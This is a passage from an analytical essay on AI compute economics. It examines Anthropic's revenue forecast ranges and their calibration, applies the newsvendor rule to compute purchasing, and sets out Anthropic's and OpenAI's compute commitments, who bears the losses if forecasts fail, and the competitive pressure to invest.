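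Nordhaus's estimate doesn't show that overbuilding is good for society, because users would also have gained from a smaller, profitable network. The case for overbuilding depends on how long the assets last after their first owners fail. Suppose a company with $100 billion of chips goes bankrupt after two years, and another company buys the chips for $30 billion. The original owner needed $26.4 billion a year on top of running costs. The new owner needs only about $12 billion a year for the remaining three years, so it can charge customers much less. After that, the chips wear out and somebody has to buy new ones at full price. Better chips may provide the same amount of computing for less money, but customers can't keep benefiting from the first investors' losses as they could with railway track or fibre.

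The buildings and power connections, which make up about a third of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, would last longer. Society would also keep the trained models and whatever people had learned from using them, but it would lose whatever else the money could have built. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the American build-out will require $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or an average of 3.6% of national output a year. That is a larger share than the country's canal, railway or telecoms booms took. Losses at that scale would spread beyond the shareholders of a few AI companies, because data-centre developers increasingly rely on leases and on loans from private credit funds. Bernstein and Cummings expect a crash to hurt anyone who owns shares, and then the wider economy as those people spend less.

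## What does a wide range of internal forecasts reveal?

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the company's revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the next year. *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, a report from the event in the newsletter Sources, says he had been using the phrase "cone of uncertainty" inside the company to describe the range of possible revenues.

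Amodei did not say which measure of revenue he meant, but he expected 2025 to end at between $8 billion and $10 billion. That fits Anthropic's run rate of about $9 billion at the end of the year and not its recognised revenue of $4.6 billion, so the $20 billion and $50 billion are best read as run rates too. On that reading, the outcome had passed the top of the range by the end of July, five months early. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) cites one unnamed person for the July figure of more than $65 billion. Anthropic itself later reported about $81 billion for October 31, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026).

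If Amodei meant recognised revenue, his forecast was much closer. Anthropic recognised $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter kept roughly to October's pace, the year's total would be about $53 billion, just above his upper figure.

### From two numbers to a distribution

Amodei gave no probabilities for either figure. In the same interview, he said Anthropic wanted to be able to pay for its compute even in the 10th percentile scenario (a result the company expects to fall below only one time in ten). A reasonable guess is therefore that $20 billion was his 10th percentile and $50 billion his 90th.

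The guess is still useful, because it shows how surprising the outcome should have been. Revenue grows by multiplication, so a lognormal distribution is a reasonable choice. In a lognormal distribution the logarithm of revenue follows a bell curve, which makes a result of twice the median as likely as a result of half the median. With a low figure *L* at the 10th percentile and a high figure *H* at the 90th:

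median = √(*L* × *H*)

log standard deviation = ln(*H*/*L*) / 2.563

The 2.563 is the number of standard deviations between the 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve. Amodei's figures give a median of $31.6 billion and a log standard deviation of 0.36. A run rate of $65 billion is 2.06 times the median, or two standard deviations above it. October's $81 billion is 2.6 standard deviations above the median.

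The odds depend heavily on the guess about which percentiles the two figures represent, but the median stays at $31.6 billion as long as those percentiles are equally far from the 50th.

| If $20bn and $50bn were the | Log standard deviation | Chance of $65bn or more | Chance of $81bn or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th and 75th percentiles | 0.68 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 12 |
| 10th and 90th percentiles | 0.36 | 1 in 46 | 1 in 235 |
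| 5th and 95th percentiles | 0.28 | 1 in 207 | 1 in 2,700 |

So the same sentence from Amodei could describe a forecaster who had ordinary good luck or one who was badly wrong. His remarks on past growth don't show which. According to TeamDay's *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem*, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous three years, and he said that extending the pattern would give $100 billion, but added, "I don't believe that." Tenfold growth from $9 billion would have meant $90 billion at the end of 2026. Two months before then, Anthropic was closer to $90 billion than to any figure in his range.

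### How a range grows with time

According to Amodei, data centres take one or two years to build, so a company ordering one in December 2025 needed a forecast for 2027 as well. The high end of his range is 2.5 times the low end after one year. The ratio after two years depends on whether one year's errors carry over into the next.

If the errors in different years are independent, unexpectedly high growth in 2026 does not help predict growth in 2027, and some of the errors cancel. The variances of the logarithms add, so the log standard deviation grows with the square root of time. After two years it is 0.36 × √2, or 0.51, and the ratio is 2.5 to the power of 1.41, about 3.7. If the errors persist, a company that grows faster than expected in one year does so again in the next, and the ratio is 2.5 × 2.5, or 6.25.

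| Years ahead | High-to-low ratio, independent errors | High-to-low ratio, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 39 |

Growth from $9 billion to the median of $31.6 billion is about 3.5-fold. Another year at that rate would put the median for the end of 2027 at $111 billion. The range would be $58 billion to $212 billion if the errors were independent, and $44 billion to $278 billion if they persisted.

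The better assumption depends on why the forecast was wrong. An error caused by a single disappointing model is temporary, but one caused by misjudging the size of the market is likely to persist. Chan and colleagues found that fast sales growth has some tendency to continue, which suggests that the truth lies between the two columns.

Amodei gave an example of an error that persists from year to year on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He started from annualised revenue of about $10 billion and asked what would happen if it grew fivefold a year rather than tenfold. Revenue would be half as large after one year ($50 billion instead of $100 billion) and a quarter as large after two ($250 billion instead of $1 trillion).

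His December ranges fit the independent case better. He gave $8 billion to $10 billion for a date four weeks away, a ratio of 1.25. The end of 2026 was 56 weeks away, or 14 times as far. With independent errors, the ratio should grow to 1.25 to the power of √14, or about 2.3, which is close to the 2.5 in his forecast for that date. All four figures were round numbers, though, so the match may be a coincidence.

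### What the width could mean

The obvious explanation is that Anthropic did not know how fast it would grow. The best evidence is its spending on compute. At a conference in May 2026, Amodei blamed Anthropic's compute problems on growth far beyond its plans, and the company had just agreed to rent an entire data centre from SpaceX, with about 220,000 chips. If its managers had privately expected $65 billion by July, they would probably have arranged more compute earlier and on better terms. Anthropic's other forecasts were also changing quickly. In October 2025 it had set a goal of up to $26 billion for 2026, and two months later Amodei's upper figure was almost twice that.

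The two figures could also have described two different futures, one in which AI models improved quickly and one in which they did not. In the lognormal distribution above, results near the middle are the most common, and there is a 27% chance of landing between $28 billion and $36 billion. If Anthropic instead saw an even chance of a $20 billion future and a $50 billion future, and its estimate for each was typically off by about 10%, the chance of landing in that middle band would be less than one in a thousand. A company in that position should prepare for both futures, because a plan built for $31.6 billion would be wrong in either.

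Amodei considers model ability and revenue separately. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), he said AI systems comparable to a "country of geniuses" could arrive in one to two years, and that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one, two or even five years later, though he was sceptical of five. These estimates would put the revenue between early 2028 and early 2033. Four years of that five-year range come from uncertainty about the delay between ability and revenue, and one from uncertainty about when the ability will arrive.

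For 2026 in particular, the models' ability was probably the smaller unknown. Claude Opus 4.5, released around the time that coding agents took off, was already on sale when Amodei spoke, and he praised it in the same interview. But he could not know how quickly companies would start paying for such agents. Later models must also have added to the year's revenue, so the effects of better models and faster adoption are hard to separate completely.

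It is hard to argue that Amodei was inflating expectations, because the result was above both of his figures. But a range can also be a way of selling, since a high upper figure attracts attention and a low bottom figure protects the speaker if sales disappoint. Investors were listening, because the *Financial Times* had just reported that Anthropic had hired a law firm to begin work on a public share offering.

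Amodei may have been promoting Anthropic as prudent. He used the range to argue that a company could ruin itself by misjudging its timing, and said that some rivals were "YOLOing", slang for taking reckless risks. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* reports that he described their assumptions as very optimistic and Anthropic's planning as conservative. A wider range strengthens his argument, which gave him a motive to stress uncertainty, but the uncertainty may still have been real.

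Legal caution is the least convincing explanation of the December range, because cautious lawyers usually prefer to give no numbers. Anthropic's prospectus contains no forecast, and Ehsan reports that it includes a warning not to treat the run rate as one. Amodei also became more guarded elsewhere. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he repeatedly declined to give figures for Anthropic and instead used invented ones for a typical AI company.

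The podcast also shows that a single forecast can hide a wide range. The interviewer pointed out that Anthropic had told investors it planned to be profitable from 2028. Amodei said this was an attempt to do the best the company could with investors, and that it might make a profit in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough. Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit that spring. An investor who saw only the 2028 date would not have known that management thought a profit was possible two years earlier.

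### What an outsider would need to see

The most useful document would be the plan that Anthropic's board saw in late 2025. If the plan assigned probabilities to both $20 billion and $50 billion, and the company used that range to decide how much to borrow and build, the uncertainty was probably genuine. If the plan's range was narrower than the one Amodei gave on stage, that would suggest he was exaggerating the uncertainty for his audience.

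An outsider would look for conditions attached to each figure, such as a model passing a certain test by June, to find out whether the figures were separate scenarios. If they were, the forecast should jump towards one end of the range once a condition is met or missed, whereas ordinary uncertainty about growth should shrink gradually as monthly sales come in.

FutureSearch, for example, published three scenarios for Anthropic. It gives a 56% probability to one in which the company keeps growing despite occasional disputes with the American government, and expects a run rate of $110 billion to $154 billion by May 2027 in that case. It gives 30% to a more favourable scenario and 14% to a worse one. The scenarios depend mostly on government policy. A reader can disagree with the 56% or with the dollar figures separately, which isn't possible with Amodei's statement.

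Comparing the forecasts a company gives to different audiences would also help. A company that shows a high range to share buyers and a low one to the banks and cloud providers that depend on its payments is adjusting its numbers to suit the reader. Legal caution would produce wording that stays the same from one filing to the next, even when sales change dramatically. All of this evidence exists, but a private company has little reason to release it, and a listed company's lawyers advise against doing so.

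### A wide range that was still too narrow

Anthropic apparently planned for a wider range than Amodei's $20 billion to $50 billion. CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth* quotes him as saying at the May conference, "We've planned for anything from it only grows a little to it grows 10x". He said annualised growth in the first quarter was 80-fold.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, correctly explains in the text that the 80-fold figure is an annualised rate, but the headline would mean a run rate of $720 billion by the end of March. Quarterly growth is annualised by raising it to the fourth power, and the fourth root of 80 is about 3, so Anthropic roughly tripled in the quarter. This agrees with the run rate of $30 billion that it had passed by April 6. The top of its planning range was tenfold annual growth, which is 1.78-fold growth in a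 quarter. Anthropic therefore finished the quarter about 68% above the top of that range, which is a large miss but much smaller than the eightfold miss suggested by comparing 80 with 10.

The full-year result may still fall within the plan's range. Tenfold growth from $9 billion is $90 billion, and the run rate was $81 billion two months before the end of 2026. The problem was that the growth came early. At a steady tenfold annual rate, Anthropic would have reached $30 billion in early July, but it got there three months sooner. A data centre timed to open in July would have been too late to serve that demand in April.

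Amodei's narrower public range missed by more. With the same median of $31.6 billion, its 10th and 90th percentiles would have had to be about $12 billion and $81 billion to include October's run rate, which is twice as wide on a logarithmic scale as the range he gave. The finance chiefs who forecast stock returns gave ranges that were too narrow by an even larger factor, although they had decades of data. A forecast of $12 billion to $81 billion sounds almost useless, which is one reason people seldom give ranges that wide.

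### What one miss can prove

An 80% range should miss one time in five, so Anthropic's revenue exceeding $50 billion is weak evidence of overconfidence, though the size of the miss strengthens that evidence.

Suppose an investor thinks it equally likely that Amodei's ranges are calibrated or that they should be twice as wide. If $20 billion and $50 billion were his 10th and 90th percentiles, the probability of a result outside that range is 20% in the first case and 52% in the second. Knowing only that he missed, the investor should raise the probability of overconfidence from 50% to 72%. Taking account of the $81 billion raises it to 87%, which leaves roughly a one in eight chance that his ranges were calibrated.

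The conclusion no longer holds if the figures were Amodei's 25th and 75th percentiles. $81 billion is then about equally likely under either possibility, so the investor should end at 51%, almost where they began. An outsider cannot tell which calculation applies without knowing the probabilities he had in mind.

Amodei's range may have been too narrow, or it may have been wide enough but centred too low. Anthropic's 2025 revenue also came in above the optimistic case, which somewhat supports the second explanation but adds only one more year. The October 2025 goal and the December range were both about 2026, so counting them as two separate misses would exaggerate the evidence.

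### A range whose centre moves

FutureSearch publishes dated forecasts with percentiles, so readers can see how an outside forecaster handles the same uncertainty. It has revised its central estimate of Anthropic's May 2027 run rate six times.

| Date in 2026 | Central estimate | Main reason or news |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 | $93bn | New Claude models, then an American export order that suspended them |
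| August 6 | $115bn | New calculation with the summer's data |
| August 20 | $140bn | Run rate of $65bn reported for July |
| August 29 | $138bn | Comparison with FutureSearch's other AI forecasts |
| October 16 | $112bn | Third-quarter revenue, a new model and a court ruling |
| October 26 | $115bn | Anthropic's prospectus |
| November 14 | $128bn | Two amended prospectuses and another new model |

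The November forecast has a 10th percentile of $92 billion and a 90th percentile of $188 billion. FutureSearch's central estimate in June was $93 billion, so a result that looked typical then would now be near the bottom of that range.

The ratio between FutureSearch's November percentiles is 2.0 for a date about six months away. If errors are independent, that corresponds to about 2.7 over a full year. This is only slightly more than Amodei's 2.5, even though FutureSearch had seen Anthropic far exceed his range.

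Past revisions to the central estimate suggest that the November range should be wider. In logarithms, the six changes between June and November combine to a standard deviation of 0.37 over five months, while the November range implies a standard deviation of only 0.28 over the next six months. If the central estimate moves as much as it did before, an 80% range should run from about $75 billion to $220 billion. Six revisions are too few to estimate this well, and the estimate could change less in the coming months now that Anthropic publishes audited figures.

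Some of the movement also came from changes in how FutureSearch interpreted the same business. It cut its estimate by 19% in mid-October, partly because revenue growth had slowed in the third quarter. Yet Ehsan calculated that Anthropic's run rate rose about 14% that same month, from $71 billion to $81 billion. Neither quarterly revenue nor run rate is reliable on its own, because quarterly revenue is out of date by the time a company reports it, and a run rate based on 28 days of usage can jump after a few good weeks.

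FutureSearch may not have used the $81 billion, since its page still described the October figure as blank after Anthropic had filled it in. Starting from $81 billion, the run rate would need to grow by about 7% a month to reach the central estimate of $128 billion, and by about 13% a month, nearly October's pace, to reach $188 billion. A single month like October would be enough to reach the 10th percentile of $92 billion, so the run rate would end that low only if Anthropic's growth almost stopped for half a year, as OpenAI's did for two months in the autumn.

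## How much compute should a company buy when demand is uncertain?

FutureSearch can revise its estimate every few weeks, but a company that orders a data centre is committed to it for years. Amodei described this problem at the DealBook Summit, in the same interview as his $20 billion to $50 billion range. Because data centres take one to two years to build, Anthropic could lose customers to competitors if it orders too few, or be unable to pay for them if it orders too many. To limit the risk of overspending, it plans around its 10th percentile scenario, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

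Amodei gave a more extreme example on the Dwarkesh Podcast (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). Suppose Anthropic expected its tenfold annual growth to continue and ordered $1 trillion a year of compute for the date when revenue should reach that level. If revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on Earth" that could prevent bankruptcy. The company would be $200 billion short in one year, more than the $146.6 billion of cash, investments and available credit that Nolan reports it had in September 2026. If the growth came a year late, revenue would be $100 billion and the shortfall $900 billion.

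Amodei's imaginary company spends all its expected revenue on compute, so it has no margin for error. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic brought in about $1.70 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. At that ratio, a company expecting $1 trillion in revenue would order about $590 billion of compute. Its revenue could then fall 41% short before it failed to cover the cost of compute, though a one-year delay would still ruin the company.

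### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who orders the day's papers in the morning and can't return the unsold ones. The seller should keep adding papers until the expected profit from one more no longer exceeds the expected loss. That point is a percentile of demand:

percentile = profit lost per missing unit / (profit lost per missing unit + loss per unused unit)

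If a dollar of compute earns $1.70 when used, buying a dollar too little costs the company 70 cents of profit, and buying a dollar too much costs it $1. The company should therefore buy enough compute to meet the 41st percentile of its demand forecast (0.7/1.7). At the 30th percentile, an extra dollar of compute has a 70% chance of making a 70-cent profit and a 30% chance of losing $1, for an average gain of 19 cents. At the 60th percentile, an extra dollar loses 32 cents on average. If a dollar of compute earned $2.00, slightly less than the $2.08 that Sacra gives for the second quarter, the company should buy enough to meet the 50th percentile.

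A company that buys only enough compute to meet the 10th percentile of demand acts as if excess hurts nine times as much as shortage. If it loses 70 cents of profit on each dollar of compute it lacks, each unused dollar would have to cost it $6.30. That makes sense only if buying too much does damage beyond the price of the compute, for example by bankrupting the company. The newsvendor rule maximises the average result over many purchases, but a bankrupt company can't make any more of them.

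Amodei's policy is probably less strict than that, because a company could buy more compute than it needs to serve the 10th percentile scenario and still be able to pay for it in that scenario. The table shows the difference, treating $20 billion and $50 billion as the 10th and 90th percentiles of a lognormal distribution and assuming $1.70 of revenue per dollar of compute. The surplus is revenue minus compute costs.

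| Demand the company can serve | Compute bill | Surplus if demand is $20bn | If $31.6bn | If $50bn or more | Average surplus | Chance that compute costs more than revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn (10th percentile) | $11.8bn | $8.2bn | $8.2bn | $8.2bn | $7.9bn | 0.3% |
| $29.2bn (41st percentile) | $17.2bn | $2.8bn | $12.0bn | $12.0bn | $9.5bn | 4% |
| $34bn (58th percentile) | $20.0bn | $0 | $11.6bn | $14.0bn | $9.1bn | 10% |
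| $50bn (90th percentile) | $29.4bn | −$9.4bn | $2.2bn | $20.6bn | $3.3bn | 42% |

A company that only needs to cover its compute bill in the 10th percentile scenario can spend $20 billion on compute, enough to serve more than the median demand. If staff and other costs took $6 billion, it could spend $14 billion on compute and serve demand up to about the 21st percentile.

In this example, buying just enough compute to meet the 10th percentile of forecast demand gives up only about a sixth of the highest average surplus and almost never loses money. The riskiest order would have earned the most, because demand passed $50 billion, but in December 2025 it would have had a 42% chance of losing money.

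Longer lead times make a cautious company order less. If Amodei's figures were his 10th and 90th percentiles, his 10th percentile for one year ahead was 63% of his median. For two years ahead, it would be 40% to 52% of the median, depending on how much forecast errors persist from one year to the next.

### Average revenue and research compute

The $1.70 is an average over all of Anthropic's compute, whereas the rule depends on the revenue from the last unit bought. A company that is short of capacity will serve the best-paying uses first, so the last unit probably earns less than average. But a customer who finds Claude unavailable may move to a rival and stay there, and Anthropic would then lose more than one sale.

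The average also mixes compute for customers with compute for research. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion, about a quarter of the $8.9 billion in total compute and infrastructure spending that Sacra's figures imply. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research compute alone, but this is more than the total, so it presumably includes other costs.) Counting only the compute that directly served customers, each dollar brought in about $6.80. But Anthropic can't treat research as optional, because customers would soon leave if it stopped training new models.

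Research does soften the cost of buying too much, because spare chips can run experiments.

| Assumption | Profit lost per missing $1 of compute | Loss per unused $1 | Percentile to buy to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue of $1.70 | $0.70 | $1.00 | 41st |
| Last unit earns only $1.30 | $0.30 | $1.00 | 23rd |
| Researchers get 50 cents of value from spare compute | $0.70 | $0.50 | 58th |
| Lost customers also take away $1 of future profit | $1.70 | $1.00 | 63rd |
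| Only compute that serves customers counts | $5.80 | $1.00 | 85th |

Outsiders can't tell which row is most accurate, because Anthropic doesn't publish how much an extra unit of compute earns. But in most rows it makes sense to buy well above the 10th percentile, so the main argument for buying less is the risk of bankruptcy.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's second amendment to its prospectus, on November 10, raised its total commitments from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion. The amounts that EconoTimes reports imply this schedule:

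| Period | Expected cost | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $70.7bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3bn | $30bn |

The first year looks consistent with the 10th-percentile policy. If Anthropic's run rate stayed at October's $81 billion all year, revenue would exceed these commitments by about $10 billion. Its other operating costs, excluding the donation charge, ran at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter, so the company would lose roughly $12 billion, which it could easily cover from its cash.

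Anthropic's revenue must grow to cover the following three years' commitments, which average $117 billion a year, 44% more than October's run rate. Anthropic has forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. It could fall about 40% short of that and still cover an average year's commitments, but it would have nothing left for other costs. The margin may be smaller still, because EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside the stated total.

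Anthropic's customers have not made comparable commitments. At the end of June, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of sales under contract, which would cover less than two months of its own commitments for the coming year. According to Kahn, Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. These contracts shift some of the risk to customers in exchange for lower prices.

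### How OpenAI's commitments compare

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders have to piece together its contracts from suppliers' filings and announcements. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) does this for both companies, leaving out data-centre leases and counting contracts at their maximum value.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Signed compute contracts | $730.4bn | $671.5bn |
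| Marked non-cancellable | none | $441.7bn |
| Partly cancellable | $42.4bn | $218bn |
| Other, or terms unknown | $688bn | about $12bn |
| Latest run rate | about $50bn | about $81bn |
| Contracts divided by run rate | 15 | 8 |

OpenAI's figure for non-cancellable contracts is zero, but it may still be unable to cancel its contracts, because the available documents don't give their terms. About $300 billion of these contracts are with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Even non-cancellable contracts can be ended in some cases. Anthropic, for example, can end its minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem.

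OpenAI has promised to spend almost twice as much as Anthropic relative to revenue. OpenAI books some partner sales net, but adjusting for this would raise Anthropic's multiple of revenue only to about 9. In July, OpenAI planned to spend about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure up to 2030, slightly more than the $840 billion of revenue it forecast for the same period. The newsvendor rule doesn't justify a purchase that brings in less than it costs. OpenAI's plan therefore makes sense only if the spending produces large profits after 2030, and investors will have to cover its other costs until then.

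The gap between the two companies' orders was once larger. In early 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's reported plan for at least 10 gigawatts of capacity with OpenAI partnerships totalling more than 30. By November, OpenAI's contracts were worth only 9% more than Anthropic's. According to AIStockWire, $245 billion of Anthropic's commitments came from contracts it signed or changed after June. Anthropic could have made these commitments without abandoning its 10th-percentile policy, because its forecasts had risen so much. FutureSearch's 10th percentile for May 2027 is $92 billion, almost twice the top of the range Amodei gave for 2026.

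### What flexibility costs

A company can also make its orders easier to change. Economists use the term "real option" for the right to expand, delay or abandon an investment later. A company usually has to pay for this right, as it would for insurance.

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX include a right to cancel. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Later agreements raised the maximum to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors estimated that the contracts would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Once the initial periods end in early 2027, Anthropic could leave for about $9.3 billion, the cost of three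 months' notice.

Anthropic pays a higher price for this flexibility. Its prospectus doesn't give the premium for short-term compute, but the third-quarter results allow a rough estimate. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute and $4.9 billion on the rest. If the rest earned $2.08 per dollar, as in the second quarter, the short-term compute earned about $1.37, which is consistent with a price about 50% higher. Some of the second quarter's compute was also short-term, so the true premium may differ.

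A 50% premium for flexibility is hard to justify on a long contract. Suppose a block of compute costs $100 million a year on a fixed three-year contract, or $150 million a year with the right to leave on three months' notice. The fixed contract costs $300 million whatever happens. The flexible one costs $450 million if demand lasts, and $187.5 million, including the notice period, if demand disappears after a year. The flexible contract is cheaper on average only if the chance that demand disappears after a year is above 57%.

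Renting at short notice makes more sense as a temporary measure. Anthropic says it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own facilities open. Being able to rent later also changes the newsvendor calculation, because a company that runs short pays the premium instead of losing the sale. If the premium is 50 cents per dollar, the company should buy long-term capacity up to the 33rd percentile of forecast demand (0.5/1.5) and rent the rest as needed. However, this works only if capacity is available to rent, which is least likely when every AI company is short at once.

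SpaceX can also end the agreement on 90 days' notice. At full delivery, its compute would cost $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as all of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter. Cape Fear Advisors point out that SpaceX can give notice from January 2027, well before much of Anthropic's other planned capacity arrives. If a rival offered more, or SpaceX wanted the chips for its own models, Anthropic might have to replace a large part of its compute within three months.

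Buying in stages is often cheaper. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, the company secures buildings and power early and delays ordering chips until its needs are clearer. On Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus, a company that stopped before buying the computing equipment would lose only $2.6 billion. But chips may be scarce or expensive by the time the company orders them, which could leave it with an empty building.

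Anthropic can't freely cancel all of the $213.8 billion of commitments that are conditional or terminable, because many of the conditions concern the supplier, such as whether it can secure money, a site or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to secure its facility lease. Such a clause saves Anthropic money if the project fails, but it doesn't let Anthropic cancel if its own sales are weak. The conditional and terminable commitments also add little flexibility in the near future, since only $4.3 billion of them falls within the first year.

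### Who bears the loss if the forecast fails

If Anthropic bought too much compute, its shareholders would bear the losses first. They now include the public investors who bought shares in its November offering, which raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If the company could no longer pay its bills, the losses would pass to its suppliers and their lenders, in an order that depends on the contracts.

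Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how one large purchase was financed. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, a chip company that profits when more TPUs go into service, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. The sale proceeds go first to the senior lenders, who hold the guaranteed debt, and Broadcom covers any shortfall, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The junior lenders, who supplied the other $4.5 billion, have no guarantee.

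The table shows who would lose if Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding, ignoring interest.

| Equipment sells for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32bn | $0 | $0 | $2.5bn |
| $15bn | $15bn | $0 | $4.5bn |
| $0 | $29bn | $1bn | $4.5bn |

The actual exposure should be smaller, because lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Anthropic's rent gradually repays the debt. The stages protect the lenders but don't give Anthropic a right to stop.

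Most of the senior debt pays 5.75% interest, and the junior debt pays 8.5%. On the $24 billion of debt at the lower rate, the difference of 2.75 percentage points comes to $660 million a year. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's guarantee, because senior lenders are repaid first and would accept a lower rate than junior lenders even without it.

Google provides similar support for five data centres that the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. Developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build them. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York, Google can cover missed rent and take over the lease. In exchange, it received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf. The debt there pays 7.75% interest, so lenders evidently see considerable risk even with Google's support.

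Guarantees like these make borrowing cheaper, but they don't reduce the damage from a bad forecast. They also concentrate the risk in companies that already depend on AI. If Anthropic defaulted because demand for AI had collapsed, Broadcom would have to pay while its own chip sales were falling and used equipment was losing value. Forlini reports that Broadcom, Google and Amazon may together provide up to $77 billion in financing for Anthropic's infrastructure. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic and buy its services, so they could lose money in several ways.

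Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. But in October Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic, wrote that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk competes with those companies, but both claims could be right, because most of the lending that Epoch AI examined relied on guarantees from large, established businesses.

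Flexible contracts also leave suppliers with more of the risk. SpaceX earned $5.03 billion, or 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If Anthropic gave notice, SpaceX would have to find another customer for the chips or use them itself.

Oracle, OpenAI's largest supplier, has taken on a longer commitment. In November, it said that after raising $20 billion it had all the funding it needed to deliver its OpenAI contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). The plan included selling shares and bonds, as well as financing from Oracle's own vendors (EconoTimes, 2026, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*). Oracle can therefore build the capacity, but if OpenAI's revenue falls far short, OpenAI may be unable to pay for it, and Oracle will still owe its bondholders.

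Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, sees little near-term contract risk for the large cloud providers. He argues in EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026) that companies specialising in compute are more exposed if shortages ease, because they borrow at high rates and need continued demand for leased capacity. While compute is scarce, a supplier that loses one AI company can rent the same chips to another. That would be much harder if demand fell across the market, and the specialists have no other large business to help repay their loans.

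## How do uncertain forecasts affect the race for compute?

The newsvendor rule treats a company as if it were the only buyer. If a company has no rivals and is unsure of demand, it often does best to wait until it knows more. But AI companies compete for the same customers and chips, and a company that waits may lose both to its rivals.

### Waiting and moving first

Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and will be worth $180 million if demand is high or $40 million if it is low, with even odds. Building now gains $10 million on average. A company that waits a year to see demand builds only if it is high, so it has an even chance of gaining $80 million. That is worth $36 million on average, after a 10% discount for the delay. More uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. If the two outcomes were $200 million and $20 million, building now would still gain $10 million on average, but waiting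 would be worth $45 million.

Waiting is worth less if a rival builds in the meantime. If the rival takes so many customers that the delayed data centre is worth only $110 million in the good case, waiting is worth less than $5 million. Waiting is better than building now only if the rival takes less than about a third of the data centre's value.

The economist Steven Grenadier analysed this trade-off in *Option Exercise Games* (2002). In his model, companies add capacity while demand moves unpredictably, and each addition lowers the price for everyone. A monopolist waits to invest until it expects a large profit. When there are many competitors, each invests at close to break-even, because a company that waited for a larger profit would lose the opportunity to a competitor. In Grenadier's 1996 model of property development, developers who judge demand correctly may still build while it is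 falling, because each fears that the other will build first.

Capacity can also discourage a rival, as Avinash Dixit showed in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980). Once a company has paid for capacity, using it costs little extra, so the company will cut prices rather than leave it idle. A rival that can see this expects lower prices and builds less. A compute contract has the same effect if the company owes the fee even when it doesn't use the chips. A contract that the company can cancel on 90 days' notice protects it from a bad forecast but does little to deter rivals.

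### Executives who feared spending too little

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, told analysts in July 2024 that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he saw being too slow as the higher risk. A few months later, Sam Altman said he wished OpenAI could spend its planned $1.4 trillion faster.

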